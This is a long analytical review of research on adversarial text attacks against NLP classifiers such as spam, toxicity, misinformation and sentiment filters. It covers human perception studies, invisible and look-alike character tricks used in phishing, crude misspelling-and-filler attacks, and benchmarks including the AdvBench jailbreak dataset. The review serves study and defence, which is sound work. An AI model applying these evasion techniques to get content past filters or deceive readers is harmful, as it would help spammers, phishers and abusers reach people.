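Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers, using film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first read five altered reviews mixed with five unaltered ones. They labelled each review positive or negative, rated how clear it was and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

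Dyrmishi and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues, call an altered text valid if people still give it the original label. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The main finding is that people would put 28% of adversarial examples in a different class, but the alterations may not explain all of that 28%, since participants also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews.

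The attacks differed a great deal in how often the altered reviews kept their label. TextFooler's reviews kept it 85.9% of the time, not significantly less often than the originals. For BAE, which uses BERT to generate words that fit the gap, the figure was 55.4%, barely better than chance. The reason, as Hauser and colleagues had already explained, is that a word can fit a sentence perfectly and mean something else.

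TextFooler fails badly if every word swap has to preserve meaning, but does rather well if only the text's overall verdict has to stay the same. The right standard depends on what the attacker needs to preserve. A spammer whose message contains a price or a telephone number needs those details intact, while someone flooding a site with praise only needs the text to remain positive.

The attacks were better at keeping the label than at looking natural. Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered reviews, and at least 46% for every attack, compared with 21.43% of the originals. When participants suspected a text, they could pick out 45% of the altered words in it. Their suspicion depended more on clarity than on grammar. They suspected 87% of the altered texts they found least clear and 26% of those they found clearest.

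Dyrmishi and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that existing attacks are "impractical in real-world scenarios where humans are involved". They told survey participants to expect computer-altered text, but ordinary readers of reviews get no such warning. Even with the warning, about 40% of the altered texts escaped suspicion, which is enough for someone who sends messages in bulk.

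*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) measured degrees of suspicion instead of asking for a yes or no. Workers rated 603 sentences from film reviews, each in its original form and in four versions, each altered by a different attack. The scale ran from 1, very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration, to 5, very confident that a computer had altered it. The originals averaged 2.05 and the altered versions 2.42, so on average workers leaned towards believing that both were unaltered human writing.

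How many altered texts count as suspicious depends on where one draws the line.

| Ratings that count as suspicious | Altered texts | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 17% |
| 2 to 5 | 71% | 61% |

Tonni and colleagues call the 27% figure "ridiculously low" and note that the other cut-off gives a result closer to that of Dyrmishi and colleagues. But that cut-off also classes 61% of original sentences as suspicious, where Dyrmishi and colleagues found 21%. The gap between altered and original sentences is 10 percentage points under either cut-off, compared with 39 in the earlier survey. It isn't clear why the two studies differ so much. Raters did find the task difficult. Of the 315 sentences judged by three raters, all three agreed completely on only 43.

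Tonni and colleagues also found that the usual automatic measures of similarity to the original text had almost no correlation with suspicion, so enforcing similarity doesn't ensure natural prose. They also trained a model to predict the suspicion ratings and added its prediction to TextFooler as a further constraint. In 18 of 23 pairs, most judges thought the constrained version looked more human than the ordinary one. The sample is small and consists of texts where TextFooler had done especially badly, but the result suggests that stilted wording is a fault of these particular attacks and not unavoidable.

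In a follow-up, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), judges saw TextFooler's output beside the original. They rated only 17% of the film reviews and 10% of a set of customer reviews as very close to it. One customer had complained about importing cables "from the us and china", and TextFooler changed "china" to "porcelain". In the earlier study, where judges read each text alone, TextFooler's film reviews had averaged 2.24 for suspicion, not reliably different from the originals. The same attack can therefore do tolerably well on non-suspicion and poorly on anything like indistinguishability.

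### Characters that nobody can see

Some changes to text are literally imperceptible, because computers store text as numeric codes and different sequences of codes can produce the same marks on a screen. Some characters are invisible, and some letters look just like letters from other alphabets. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used such differences to make changes that a reader cannot see even with both versions side by side. One such change could noticeably degrade a vulnerable model, and three could make most models useless. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google without any knowledge of the underlying models.

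*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) had already tested a looser version of the idea, replacing characters with ones that merely resemble them. It found that these substitutions badly hurt language models' performance, while people could still read the text with little or no difficulty.

Criminals had also used invisible characters. *Fall of Giants* (2021) cites a phishing campaign, discovered by the security firm Avanan in 2018, in which attackers hid them inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) checked which alterations survive delivery as real text messages and tried them on spam-filtering apps, online services and public models. Every system tested was still vulnerable to manipulated messages. Training a model on one type of alteration protected it well against similar ones but much less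 against look-alike characters.

Attacks that exploit how software reads characters are the best case in text for taking imperceptible changes seriously as a security problem. The attacker has a specific goal, which is to send a link that looks ordinary to the victim but that the filter does not recognize. These attacks do little to support research on synonyms, because a better grasp of what words mean would not help a model resist them. Boucher and colleagues recommend that operators clean the input before it reaches the model, as conventional programs do.

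### Colluding, neutral and deceived readers

Chen and colleagues argue that real attackers, such as someone trying to get offensive content past a filter, don't need imperceptible changes. Tonni and colleagues answer that other attackers do need their text to look genuine. A phishing email must evade the spam filter and then convince its recipient, and standard security advice is to look for errors and poor writing. A fake review must get past the site's filter without customers dismissing it as machine-made. Dyrmishi and colleagues make a similar argument about fake news. Their example is an altered story featuring a "Donald Hobo", which few readers would believe even if it evaded a detector.

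Both sides are right about their own examples, because the examples have different readers.

| Reader | Example | What the text must do |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | Someone who downloads a pirated book | Remain readable with some effort |
| Neutral | Someone who comes across an abusive post | Get its message across at once |
| Deceived | The recipient of a phishing email | Get its message across and pass for genuine |

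Colluding readers will work through strange spellings, just as the boxing fans put up with a cropped picture. Neutral readers have no reason to make that effort, so the message has to be plain, but the attack can still work if they notice the alteration. An insult with a symbol in place of a letter is still an insult. Dyrmishi and colleagues list hate speech beside phishing as text that must be both valid and natural, yet they explain that it fails when readers don't perceive it as hateful, which is a failure of meaning and has little to do with whether the text looks natural.

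An adversarial text needs to avoid suspicion only when the attacker has to deceive a reader. Even then, it does not need to resemble an original, because the victim of a phishing email has never seen an earlier draft. The phisher can write a fluent new message from scratch, which the similarity threshold of the standard attack would forbid. The reply to the critics therefore gives good reason to measure whether readers find a text suspicious, but only weak support for measuring how many words it shares with its source.

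Asking readers whether a computer altered a text is also an imperfect way to test what a phisher cares about, which is whether the email seems fraudulent. A dropped letter may look like human error and still make a bank's email look fake. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler's reviews usually kept their label but aroused suspicion 61.5% of the time. An attacker could often accept that result if readers were neutral, but it would be poor if the attack had to deceive them. However, the texts were film and business reviews, and neither that survey nor the graded study by Tonni and colleagues asked anyone to judge a phishing email.

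## Who would attack a sentiment or entailment classifier

The human studies mostly used reviews because researchers had mostly attacked sentiment classifiers. In an appendix to their 2022 critique, Chen and colleagues listed the tasks on which eleven papers from 2018 to 2021 had tested attacks.

| Task | Papers that tested it |
|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 11 |
| Entailment classification | 9 |
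| Sorting news by topic | 8 |
| Fake-news detection | 2 |
| Hate-speech detection | 1 |

Only fake-news and hate-speech detection have an obvious adversary, and only three of the eleven papers tested either. Chen and colleagues chose the papers themselves, so the counts don't show how common these tasks were across the field. They left out DeepWordBug, for example, although they used that attack in their own experiments. Four of the papers share at least one author with the critique, so Chen and colleagues were also criticising some of their own work.

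Habit probably explains much of the pattern. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used six of the seven datasets on which Jin and colleagues had tested TextFooler, and Jin and colleagues had taken their procedure from an earlier paper. Using the same texts makes it easier to compare a new attack with an old one. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about images, suggests that small perturbations were also popular because one short equation defines them and they require no knowledge of the application. By contrast, a researcher who wanted to attack a spam filter properly would have to learn something about spam.

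### Security claims and the tasks behind them

Jin and colleagues open by warning that adversarial examples raise "serious concerns regarding the security and integrity" of machine learning algorithms. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) name specific applications, writing of "significant security issues" in spam filtering, fake-news detection and sentiment analysis. They tested their attack, PWWS, on film reviews, news topics and the topics of questions on Yahoo! Answers.

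One successful attack altered a news story about South Korea's allies playing down its secret uranium experiments. Replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" made the classifier change its label from "Sci/Tech" to "World". It is hard to think of anyone who would benefit from this, and "World" is arguably the better label.

Li and colleagues make no such security claims. They study attacks to make neural networks more dependable, and their introduction does not mention an attacker. But they did test a security task, fake-news detection, which the paper with the most specific security claims did not. They cut the detector's accuracy from 97.8% to 15.5% by changing about 1% of the words. This took an average of 1,558 queries per article, each of which had to return a confidence score.

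The combination persisted after the critique. Waghela (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, still describes attacks on NLP systems as a major security threat and aims for imperceptibility. *Breaking BERT* (2025) attacks a sentiment classifier for Twitter.

### Three possible attackers

Someone may have a motive to attack these classifiers even if nobody wrote it down. The most plausible attackers are a seller who wants better reviews, a trader who wants to mislead software that reads the news, and a propagandist who wants to get past an automatic fact checker.

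| Attacker | Goal | Gain | Cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Make a shopping site's software count reviews as favourable | More sales | Write or buy favourable reviews |
| Trader | Make trading software misjudge a company | Profit from the price movement | Publish a false story |
| Propagandist | Make a fact checker accept a false claim | The claim spreads without a warning | Make a claim that no available evidence addresses |

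The seller has an obvious motive but almost no use for the attack. Customers write the reviews, and a seller can't normally edit them on somebody else's site. A seller who could edit them would do better to replace a bad review entirely. Chen and colleagues point out that fake reviews are a real problem, but a seller's fake reviews are meant to be favourable, so the seller wants the sentiment classifier to label them correctly. The seller has to fool a separate program that detects fake reviews, and Chen and colleagues include that detection task in their benchmark.

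An angry customer is a slightly more plausible attacker. If a site buries reviews that its software labels negative, the customer might want to write a complaint that people understand and the software misses. But the customer would be rewording their own text, and in 2019 ordinary grammar was enough to do this without a search through synonyms. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". The services failed to label these sentences negative 98% to 100% of the time.

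Finance offers a stronger case, because companies already choose their words with software in mind. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Software accounted for 78% of downloads of these reports in 2016, up from 39% in 2003, according to NBER's summary of an earlier version of the study, *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In 2011 two researchers published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and it became common for programs that read such reports to use it. Companies that expected many machine readers then used the listed words less, relative to close synonyms that were not on the list.

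This is the nearest real equivalent of a synonym attack, but the companies were editing their own reports, which did not have to resemble any earlier draft. The effect was also small. A share of machine downloads one standard deviation higher was associated with a fall of 0.1 percentage points in listed negative words as a share of the whole text. This is a correlation, although the timing and the contrast with unlisted synonyms make other explanations less likely, and Cao and colleagues found a stronger effect in companies with more to gain.

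An outside trader has to get text into the software's news feed. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* by adding a slightly altered copy of a real tweet. The copy misled three models that predict share prices and caused heavy losses in simulated trading. Anyone can post a tweet, so a real trader could do this, but the trader would not need to start from somebody else's wording. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, simulated a trading program that learned to raise its profits by writing slanted posts.

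Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov ran the most direct test of altering other people's text in 2026. They changed one day's headlines by inserting hidden text or replacing letters with look-alikes. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), these changes reduced simulated annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 at worst. The two methods fooled FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text, 67% and 99% of the time.

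A trader could also invent news rather than alter it. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) lists both altered headlines and invented press releases as ways to manipulate trading software, and inventing a press release doesn't require access to a publisher's text. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, assumed an attacker who has only a public social media account and knows nothing about the trading program. Plainly worded false news changed the program's decision 62% of the time on average. That figure counts any change in the action or the number of shares, so the attacker didn't necessarily get the trade they wanted. Still, two messages of about 30 words each worked every time on all 15 stocks in the test.

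Such lies moved stock prices before people used language models to analyze the news. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) cites a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon, filed through the SEC's own system in 2015, that sent the shares up 20%.

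Unlike a hoax, a headline altered with hidden characters still shows readers the true story, so nobody has a reason to issue a denial. This gives a trader who can tamper with a news feed a good reason to make invisible changes. Synonym swaps lack this advantage because readers can see them.

The propagandist comes closest to needing something like the standard attack. An automatic fact checker could use an entailment classifier to compare a piece of evidence, given as the first sentence, with a claim, given as the second. If the classifier detects a contradiction, the checker attaches a warning. The propagandist wants to spread a particular claim, so any rewording has to preserve its meaning, and rewording it until the classifier no longer detects a contradiction could well work. Li and colleagues altered the two sentences separately on SNLI, a standard entailment dataset, and found the second,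 which is the one the propagandist writes, easier to attack. BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 7.4% when they changed the second sentence and to 16.1% when they changed the first.

Small changes to somebody else's text would help the propagandist much less. Propagandists can rarely edit a newspaper's archive, and someone who can edit a source that the checker relies on could just insert a false statement. The reworded claim also doesn't have to stay close to the first draft, as long as readers get the point. We can learn little about fact checking from these experiments, because the SNLI sentences come from image captions. The accuracy figures also combine every kind of error, whereas the propagandist benefits only if the classifier misses a contradiction.

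### Tests that need no attacker

The best defence of this research is that it never needed an attacker. A model can score well on a test set by relying on shortcuts, because the test texts usually contain the same regularities as the training texts. Deliberately awkward inputs can reveal those shortcuts. On this view, entailment is a sensible task because a model should have to understand two sentences to compare them. Sentiment is convenient because most people can tell whether a review is favourable.

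*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had this aim. Jia and Liang tested programs that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. When they added a sentence saying that a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", one program's answer changed to Jeff Dean.

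The average score of sixteen published models, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores fell too, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but the procedure used the most damaging of up to five added sentences. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2%. The added sentence is in plain sight and nobody gains from the wrong answer. Neither fact weakens the experiment, because Jia and Liang wanted to know whether the models could distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely resembles it.

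Ribeiro and colleagues based CheckList on the software engineering practice of testing what a program does without looking at its code. The method guides testers through abilities such as handling negation, names and spelling mistakes. Swapping two neighbouring letters in tweets to airlines changed the predictions of three commercial sentiment services 5.6% to 10.4% of the time. Airline customers make such mistakes without meaning to deceive, so a company using one of these services has a reason to care. A team that had already tested its commercial sentiment model extensively found new bugs with CheckList.

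### Different purposes, different rules

Chen and colleagues distinguish four purposes for adversarial text and complain that most papers mix them. Each purpose implies its own rules.

| Purpose | Question | Sensible access to the model | What the text must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | What could an intruder achieve? | Usually only the verdict | Deliver what the attacker wants |
| Evaluation | How well does the model cope with varied input? | Everything the tester has | Resemble plausible input and have a known correct label |
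| Explanation | What drives the model's decisions? | Everything the tester has | Isolate the feature under study |
| Augmentation | Does training on such text improve the model? | Everything the developer has | Keep a correct label |

Someone posting abuse on a social network learns only whether the post went through. The network's own engineers have the model's weights, and ignoring useful information would weaken their test. Limiting how much the text can change also makes more sense for training data, where a wrong label does harm, than for an insult, which only has to stay insulting.

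Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks relying only on confidence scores, as TextFooler does, may have limited value for any purpose, because they assume that an intruder can see those scores and that a tester can see nothing more. This goes too far, because testers sometimes have good reason to use only a model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately treated models as black boxes so that they could run the same tests on any model, including services whose weights they couldn't obtain. For very large models, computing gradients may also be too slow to be worthwhile.

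The defence fails for researchers who claimed a security result. Ren and colleagues invoked spam and fake news when presenting PWWS, so it is fair to ask who wants a news story filed under the wrong topic. The question would be unfair if they had presented PWWS purely as a way to probe classifiers. Jin and colleagues had a legitimate purpose, to evaluate and improve models, but they also wrote of "maliciously crafted" examples. They trained the target models themselves, yet did not let their attack use the models' weights. A tester may have practical reasons for that restriction, but they present it as a limit on what "the attacker" knows. Goodfellow's defence of small perturbations as basic science also excuses a missing attacker but not an unsupported claim about security.

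Altered texts whose meaning has changed are also a problem if the work is called a stress test, because a tester needs to know the right answer at least as much as an attacker does. The human studies found many such texts. A high attack success rate also doesn't measure how often ordinary users will run into the problem, since the attack searches for wording that makes the model fail.

### The 2023 proposal for evaluation

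Much of the same team addressed these problems the following year. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) argues that testers usually pick one attack by intuition and get a single, uninformative score. It proposes testing a model on eight kinds of change to its input instead. Three affect characters (typos, look-alikes and sound-alikes), three affect words (synonyms, words that fit the context and changes of inflection), and two affect whole sentences (altered syntax and added distractions).

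The framework tags each kind of change by whether it mainly imitates ordinary users, malicious attackers or both. Character changes are tagged as both. Synonym substitution, the main method in the papers that discussed security, is tagged only as ordinary variation. The framework also drops the requirement that changes be imperceptible, because real users' typos are easy to see.

The tester may use the model's scores and gradients, although Chen and colleagues found that gradients gave no advantage in their 2023 pilot experiments. They generated at least 100 variants of each text at every level of alteration. The average is the share of variants that the model classifies correctly, and the worst case is the share of texts for which it classifies every variant correctly. The table shows both for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on film reviews with random typos.

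| Characters altered | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5% | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 0.4% |

At the 5% level, a careless typist would rarely cause an error, but someone who could keep trying different typos would cause one on most reviews. A single attack success rate would not have shown this difference.

The proposal handles changes of meaning by giving less weight to heavily altered text. Let θ₁, …, θₙ be the model's scores from the most altered level to the least. The overall score is the last value of

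V₁ = θ₁, Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

With β set to 0.5, the lightest level accounts for half of the overall score and the next level for a quarter. Chen and colleagues advise a smaller β for high-stakes uses to emphasise heavily altered text, but in this formula a smaller β gives such text less weight.

The weighting suits typos better than synonyms. Annotators checked whether the label and the relevant meaning had survived in 50 successful examples of each kind at each level. For typos, 96% passed at the 5% level and only 6% at the 50% level, so counting the lightest changes most is reasonable. For synonyms, only 44% passed at the 5% level, so the most heavily weighted part of the score still relies on many examples with the wrong meaning or label.

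## The 2022 proposal to start from real attackers

Chen and colleagues separated security from the other purposes of adversarial text, then proposed a way to study it. Most of the team was from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and one member was from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. They listed the problems with existing attacks, assembled data for tasks where someone might want to evade a filter, and wrote a deliberately crude attack as a baseline for other researchers.

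### Four faults in the usual attack

The attacker in the 2022 proposal wants to post an offensive message on a site that filters such messages. The message has to get past the filter, and readers have to understand it. For this attacker, the usual attack has four faults.

1. It relies on confidence scores or gradients. The site reveals only whether the post went through.
2. It has to stay close to the original text or read fluently. The person posting only needs the offensive meaning to survive.
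3. It often takes hundreds of queries for each text, which makes it slow and unlikely in practice.
4. It draws on linguistic databases or other language models, as if every attacker were an NLP specialist. Anyone can post hate speech, and people who do so try simple tricks.

One example in the 2022 proposal shows how an attack can follow the usual rules and still be useless to a real attacker. PWWS, the synonym attack by Ren and colleagues, turned an obscene joke about a toaster into "I was all over the bally topographic because the wassailer have breast". Each swap has some basis in a dictionary, but the result wouldn't offend anyone.

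Chen and colleagues therefore rank an attacker's goals. They give first priority to fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning, and keeping queries and computing time low. Making small changes and writing fluent, grammatical text come second. The harmful meaning depends on the task. An abusive post must remain abusive, and a spam email must still deliver the same unwanted message.

They concede that spam and fake news work better when the text is fluent and looks natural, and say that quality should come second only when it conflicts with the other goals. But an attacker who has to deceive readers can't treat looking genuine as secondary, so ranking quality below the other goals suits abusive posts better than fake reviews or fraudulent email.

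The complaint about expertise has held up least well. It was already somewhat weak in 2022, because Chen and colleagues ran the earlier attacks from OpenAttack, a free package that anyone with some programming experience could use. They also thought attacks based on paraphrasing were unlikely in practice because they require a paraphrasing model, but ChatGPT soon gave the public one. They were fairly cautious on this point, though, and asked researchers to give "some attention" to simple methods alongside the sophisticated ones.

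### Advbench, and the other AdvBench

To replace sentiment and entailment as test cases, Chen and colleagues collected ten existing datasets for five tasks and called the collection Advbench.

| Task | Datasets | What the classifier should detect |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | LUN, SATNews | Satire, hoaxes and propaganda in LUN; satire in SATNews |
| Disinformation | Amazon-LB, CGFake | Unverified reviews of beauty products; computer-generated reviews |
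| Toxicity | HSOL, Jigsaw2018 | Hateful or offensive tweets; toxic comments on Wikipedia |
| Spam | Enron, SpamAssassin | Unwanted email |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE, FAS | Sensitive passages in the emails of the energy company Enron |

The toxicity and spam datasets have obvious adversaries, but the others need more explanation than they get. SATNews takes its satire from 14 websites that openly say they publish satire, so it is hard to see who is trying to deceive anyone. A satirical site might object to a misinformation label, but removing that label would correct a mistake. Amazon-LB labels reviews by whether they are verified, and an unverified review can be honest. For sensitive information, the attacker is presumably an employee trying to get secrets past a company's filter, although Chen and colleagues describe the task only as preventing leaks.

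Their formal definition of an attack also keeps a weakness of the older research, because it counts any wrong label as a success.

The collection's name, AdvBench, now causes confusion because Zou and colleagues, who developed the GCG jailbreak method, used it for a different dataset in 2023. Their dataset contains harmful requests and statements for testing chat models, and an attack succeeds if the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. The 2022 collection contains posts, reviews, articles and emails for testing classifiers, and an attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the wrong label. Success rates on the two are therefore not comparable. In papers about jailbreaks, "AdvBench" almost always refers to the 2023 dataset.

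### How the crude attack compared

Chen and colleagues' own attack, ROCKET, combines crude misspelling with irrelevant filler and tries variants until one evades the classifier or the attack reaches a limit. They compared it with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug and SememePSO, which searches for damaging combinations of word swaps. Every attack had access only to the classifier's decisions. The target was always BERT-base, the smaller standard version of BERT, trained separately on each dataset.

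They conclude that ROCKET was better overall. On success rate alone, it came first on four of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Average length in words | ROCKET's success rate | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | 499 | 7.2% | 7.0% (BERT-Attack) |
| SATNews | 647 | 4.4% | 30.6% (BERT-Attack) |
| Amazon-LB | 100 | 38.7% | 43.0% (BERT-Attack) |
| CGFake | 67 | 97.2% | 94.6% (BERT-Attack) |
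| HSOL | 14 | 72.4% | 85.4% (DeepWordBug) |
| Jigsaw2018 | 58 | 64.2% | 57.6% (DeepWordBug) |
| Enron | 312 | 6.5% | 1.4% (BERT-Attack) |
| SpamAssassin | 309 | 1.1% | 2.2% (BERT-Attack) |
| EDENCE | 22 | 84.5% | 90.3% (BERT-Attack) |
| FAS | 29 | 82.0% | 92.4% (BERT-Attack) |

BERT-Attack came first on five datasets but needed far more queries than ROCKET, averaging 4,336 on SpamAssassin compared with ROCKET's 60. DeepWordBug is a closer rival, since it also alters characters and used fewer queries than ROCKET on four datasets. ROCKET averaged more than 200 queries on three datasets, so the objection that hundreds of queries are unrealistic applies to it too. When Chen and colleagues capped queries on three of the datasets, ROCKET did better than the other attacks.

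The better argument for ROCKET is that its texts usually kept their meaning. Three annotators compared 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each attack on the disinformation and toxicity tasks. They scored a pair 2 if the harmful meaning survived intact, 1 if it was ambiguous and 0 if it was gone. For toxic posts, ROCKET scored 1.98 and BERT-Attack scored 0.35, so most of BERT-Attack's successful texts were no longer clearly abusive.

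Chen and colleagues note that the success rates are too high if one takes validity into account, but they do not adjust them. A rough adjustment is easy to make. If s is the success rate, averaged over a task's two datasets, and v is the validity score, then the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and keep the meaning is about

s · v / 2

This treats an ambiguous text as half a success.

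| Attack | Validity, reviews | Adjusted success, reviews | Validity, toxic posts | Adjusted success, toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 1.78 | 60% | 1.98 | 68% |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 2.00 | 41% | 1.03 | 37% |
| SememePSO | 1.56 | 35% | 0.69 | 20% |
| PWWS | 1.27 | 28% | 0.94 | 7% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.45 | 15% | 0.35 | 9% |
| TextFooler | 1.71 | 12% | 0.87 | 5% |

ROCKET now leads clearly on both tasks, which supports the decision to treat validity as a main goal. BERT-Attack, which had looked like the strongest rival, falls well behind. However, the annotators did not judge whether a customer would believe a review full of misspellings and filler, so the figures for reviews probably overstate ROCKET's performance.

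### Spam filters held up against everything

No attack succeeded on more than 6.5% of the texts in either spam dataset. This is equally awkward for the older research, which often cited spam filters as a reason for concern, and for the new proposal, whose supposedly realistic attack didn't beat the filters either.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low success rates on spam and misinformation to decision-only access and to distinctive features of these tasks, on which the classifier was very accurate. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier was also 99.1% accurate on CGFake, where ROCKET fooled it 97.2% of the time. Length may matter more. ROCKET succeeded on fewer than 8% of texts in the four datasets that average over 300 words, and on at least 38% in the other six. A long email gives the classifier many clues, and damaging a few of them may not be enough to fool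 it. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't vary length separately.

The results also do not show that spam filters are secure. The attacks could only modify existing emails, while a spammer can write a new one. The classifiers used only the body of each email, without the subject or the sender's address. Even a 6.5% success rate could be useful to someone who sends spam in bulk.

### How realistic was the experiment?

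The earlier attacks were at a disadvantage. TextFooler, for example, had to work without the confidence scores that normally guide it. This fairly tests what a real attacker could do with TextFooler, but it doesn't show how well word substitution works when designed for decision-only access. Maheshwary and colleagues had published such an attack in 2021, and Chen and colleagues included it in their survey of earlier papers but left it out of the experiment.

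ROCKET was not entirely realistic either. On the HSOL tweets, which average 14 words, it made about 1,083 single-character edits per text, nearly all of them presumably filler. Twitter then limited tweets to 280 characters, so many of these messages would have been too long to post. Chen and colleagues also adjusted ROCKET's settings for each task, partly according to how well the attack worked, which an ordinary person with one account could not easily do.

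Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict a text more easily. ROCKET lowered the perplexity of the tweets by about 98% while adding an average of 45 grammatical errors to each. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because language models are trained on so much informal writing that resembles ROCKET's output. A simpler explanation is that the repetitive filler ROCKET adds is easy to predict. Under either explanation, perplexity is a poor guide to whether a person would find a text natural.

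Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that replaces unusually rare words with more common ones. On HSOL it detected 86% of TextFooler's successful texts but only 30% of ROCKET's. They take this as evidence that defences need to improve, but this one was built to catch word swaps, so its weakness against misspellings is unsurprising. Researchers had already published defences against misspelled text, and Chen and colleagues cite some of these without testing them. The test also included no defender who could respond to ROCKET, whereas a site's engineers would soon notice posts stuffed with filler and add a rule against them.

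The evidence that ROCKET resembles real attacks is thin. Chen and colleagues say they drew its rules from user data, practitioners' experience, earlier NLP papers, competition reports and their own intuition. They print five real examples, all Chinese social media posts, and do not count how often people use each trick. The examples make the rules plausible but can't show that they are typical, especially in English email.

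The paper acknowledges one of these limits, the use of a single model, and explains that testing on ten datasets left no computing power for others. The argument for starting from real attackers is persuasive, but the experiment only partly supports it. The results show that a crude attack can compete with sophisticated ones on short texts when the attacker sees only the classifier's decisions. Because none of the classifiers was a filter that a company had deployed, the experiment doesn't show that the crude attack would work on a real platform.

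### Benchmarks for credibility

Misinformation research adopted the proposal's choice of tasks more readily than the rest of it. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect biased news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. The paper cites Chen and colleagues on the need for realistic conditions and on how security applications limit queries.

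BODEGA improves on the earlier proposal by offering a test that counts only errors in which the classifier accepts text that is not credible. It also covers more than one kind of model. In fact checking, the best attack on Google's Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on the much smaller BERT, so using an old model in 2022 did not necessarily exaggerate the danger.

BODEGA, however, returns to the older assumptions about the attacker's access. The attacker receives a confidence score for every query, can send unlimited queries and even has the classifier's training data. Przybyła and colleagues admit that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. They argue that query limits differ between services, so the benchmark counts queries without limiting them. They also expect that regulation may force platforms to disclose more. These are reasonable grounds for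 a general benchmark, but a benchmark built this way doesn't show which of the attacks anyone could carry out today.

The scoring also reverses the order of priorities. For an attack that changes the classifier's decision, the score is

similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

Both values run from 0 to 1, and an attack that doesn't change the decision scores 0. The character measure divides the number of single-character edits by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1. If someone adds 1,000 characters of filler to a 100-character post, the measure is 1 − 1,000/1,100, or about 0.09. ROCKET would score very low on BODEGA even if every reader understood its posts.

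In 2024 the organisers of CheckThat!, an annual set of competitions on misinformation, used BODEGA for a contest between attacks. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries from six teams. The attackers again received scores and could send unlimited queries. One team averaged more than 15,000 queries per text against a rumour detector.

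The organisers and contestants then checked by hand whether the attacks had preserved meaning. They judged 100 texts from each team's successful attacks on a fact-checking classifier that the organisers had trained to resist attacks. The table compares their judgments with the overall ranking. Its last column is the product of the two before it and estimates how often each team both changed the classifier's decision and kept the meaning.

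| Team | Overall rank | Changed the decision | Kept the meaning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 1 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 2 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | 3 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 4 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 5 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 6 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams at the top of the ranking almost never produced a usable text in this test, while the two at the bottom often did. SINAI replaced letters with look-alikes, while OpenFact and TextTrojaners swapped words. OpenFact often changed details such as times and places, which can turn a false claim into a true one or the reverse. The organisers chose fact checking for this test because a single word is most likely to matter there, so the gap would probably be smaller for a long article that the classifier judges by its style. The two initial annotators also disagreed fairly often,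 but the difference between 11% and 99% is too large for that to explain, and it is good evidence for checking validity before ranking attacks.

Przybyła and colleagues also qualify the case for crude attacks, noting that people can refuse to engage with a message that looks artificial or distorted, and that neither the automatic score nor the human check measured this. They agree with the 2022 critique in their advice to platforms, which is that limiting access to the classifier would be a first line of defence because the better attacks needed so many queries.

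### Does abuse have to look natural?

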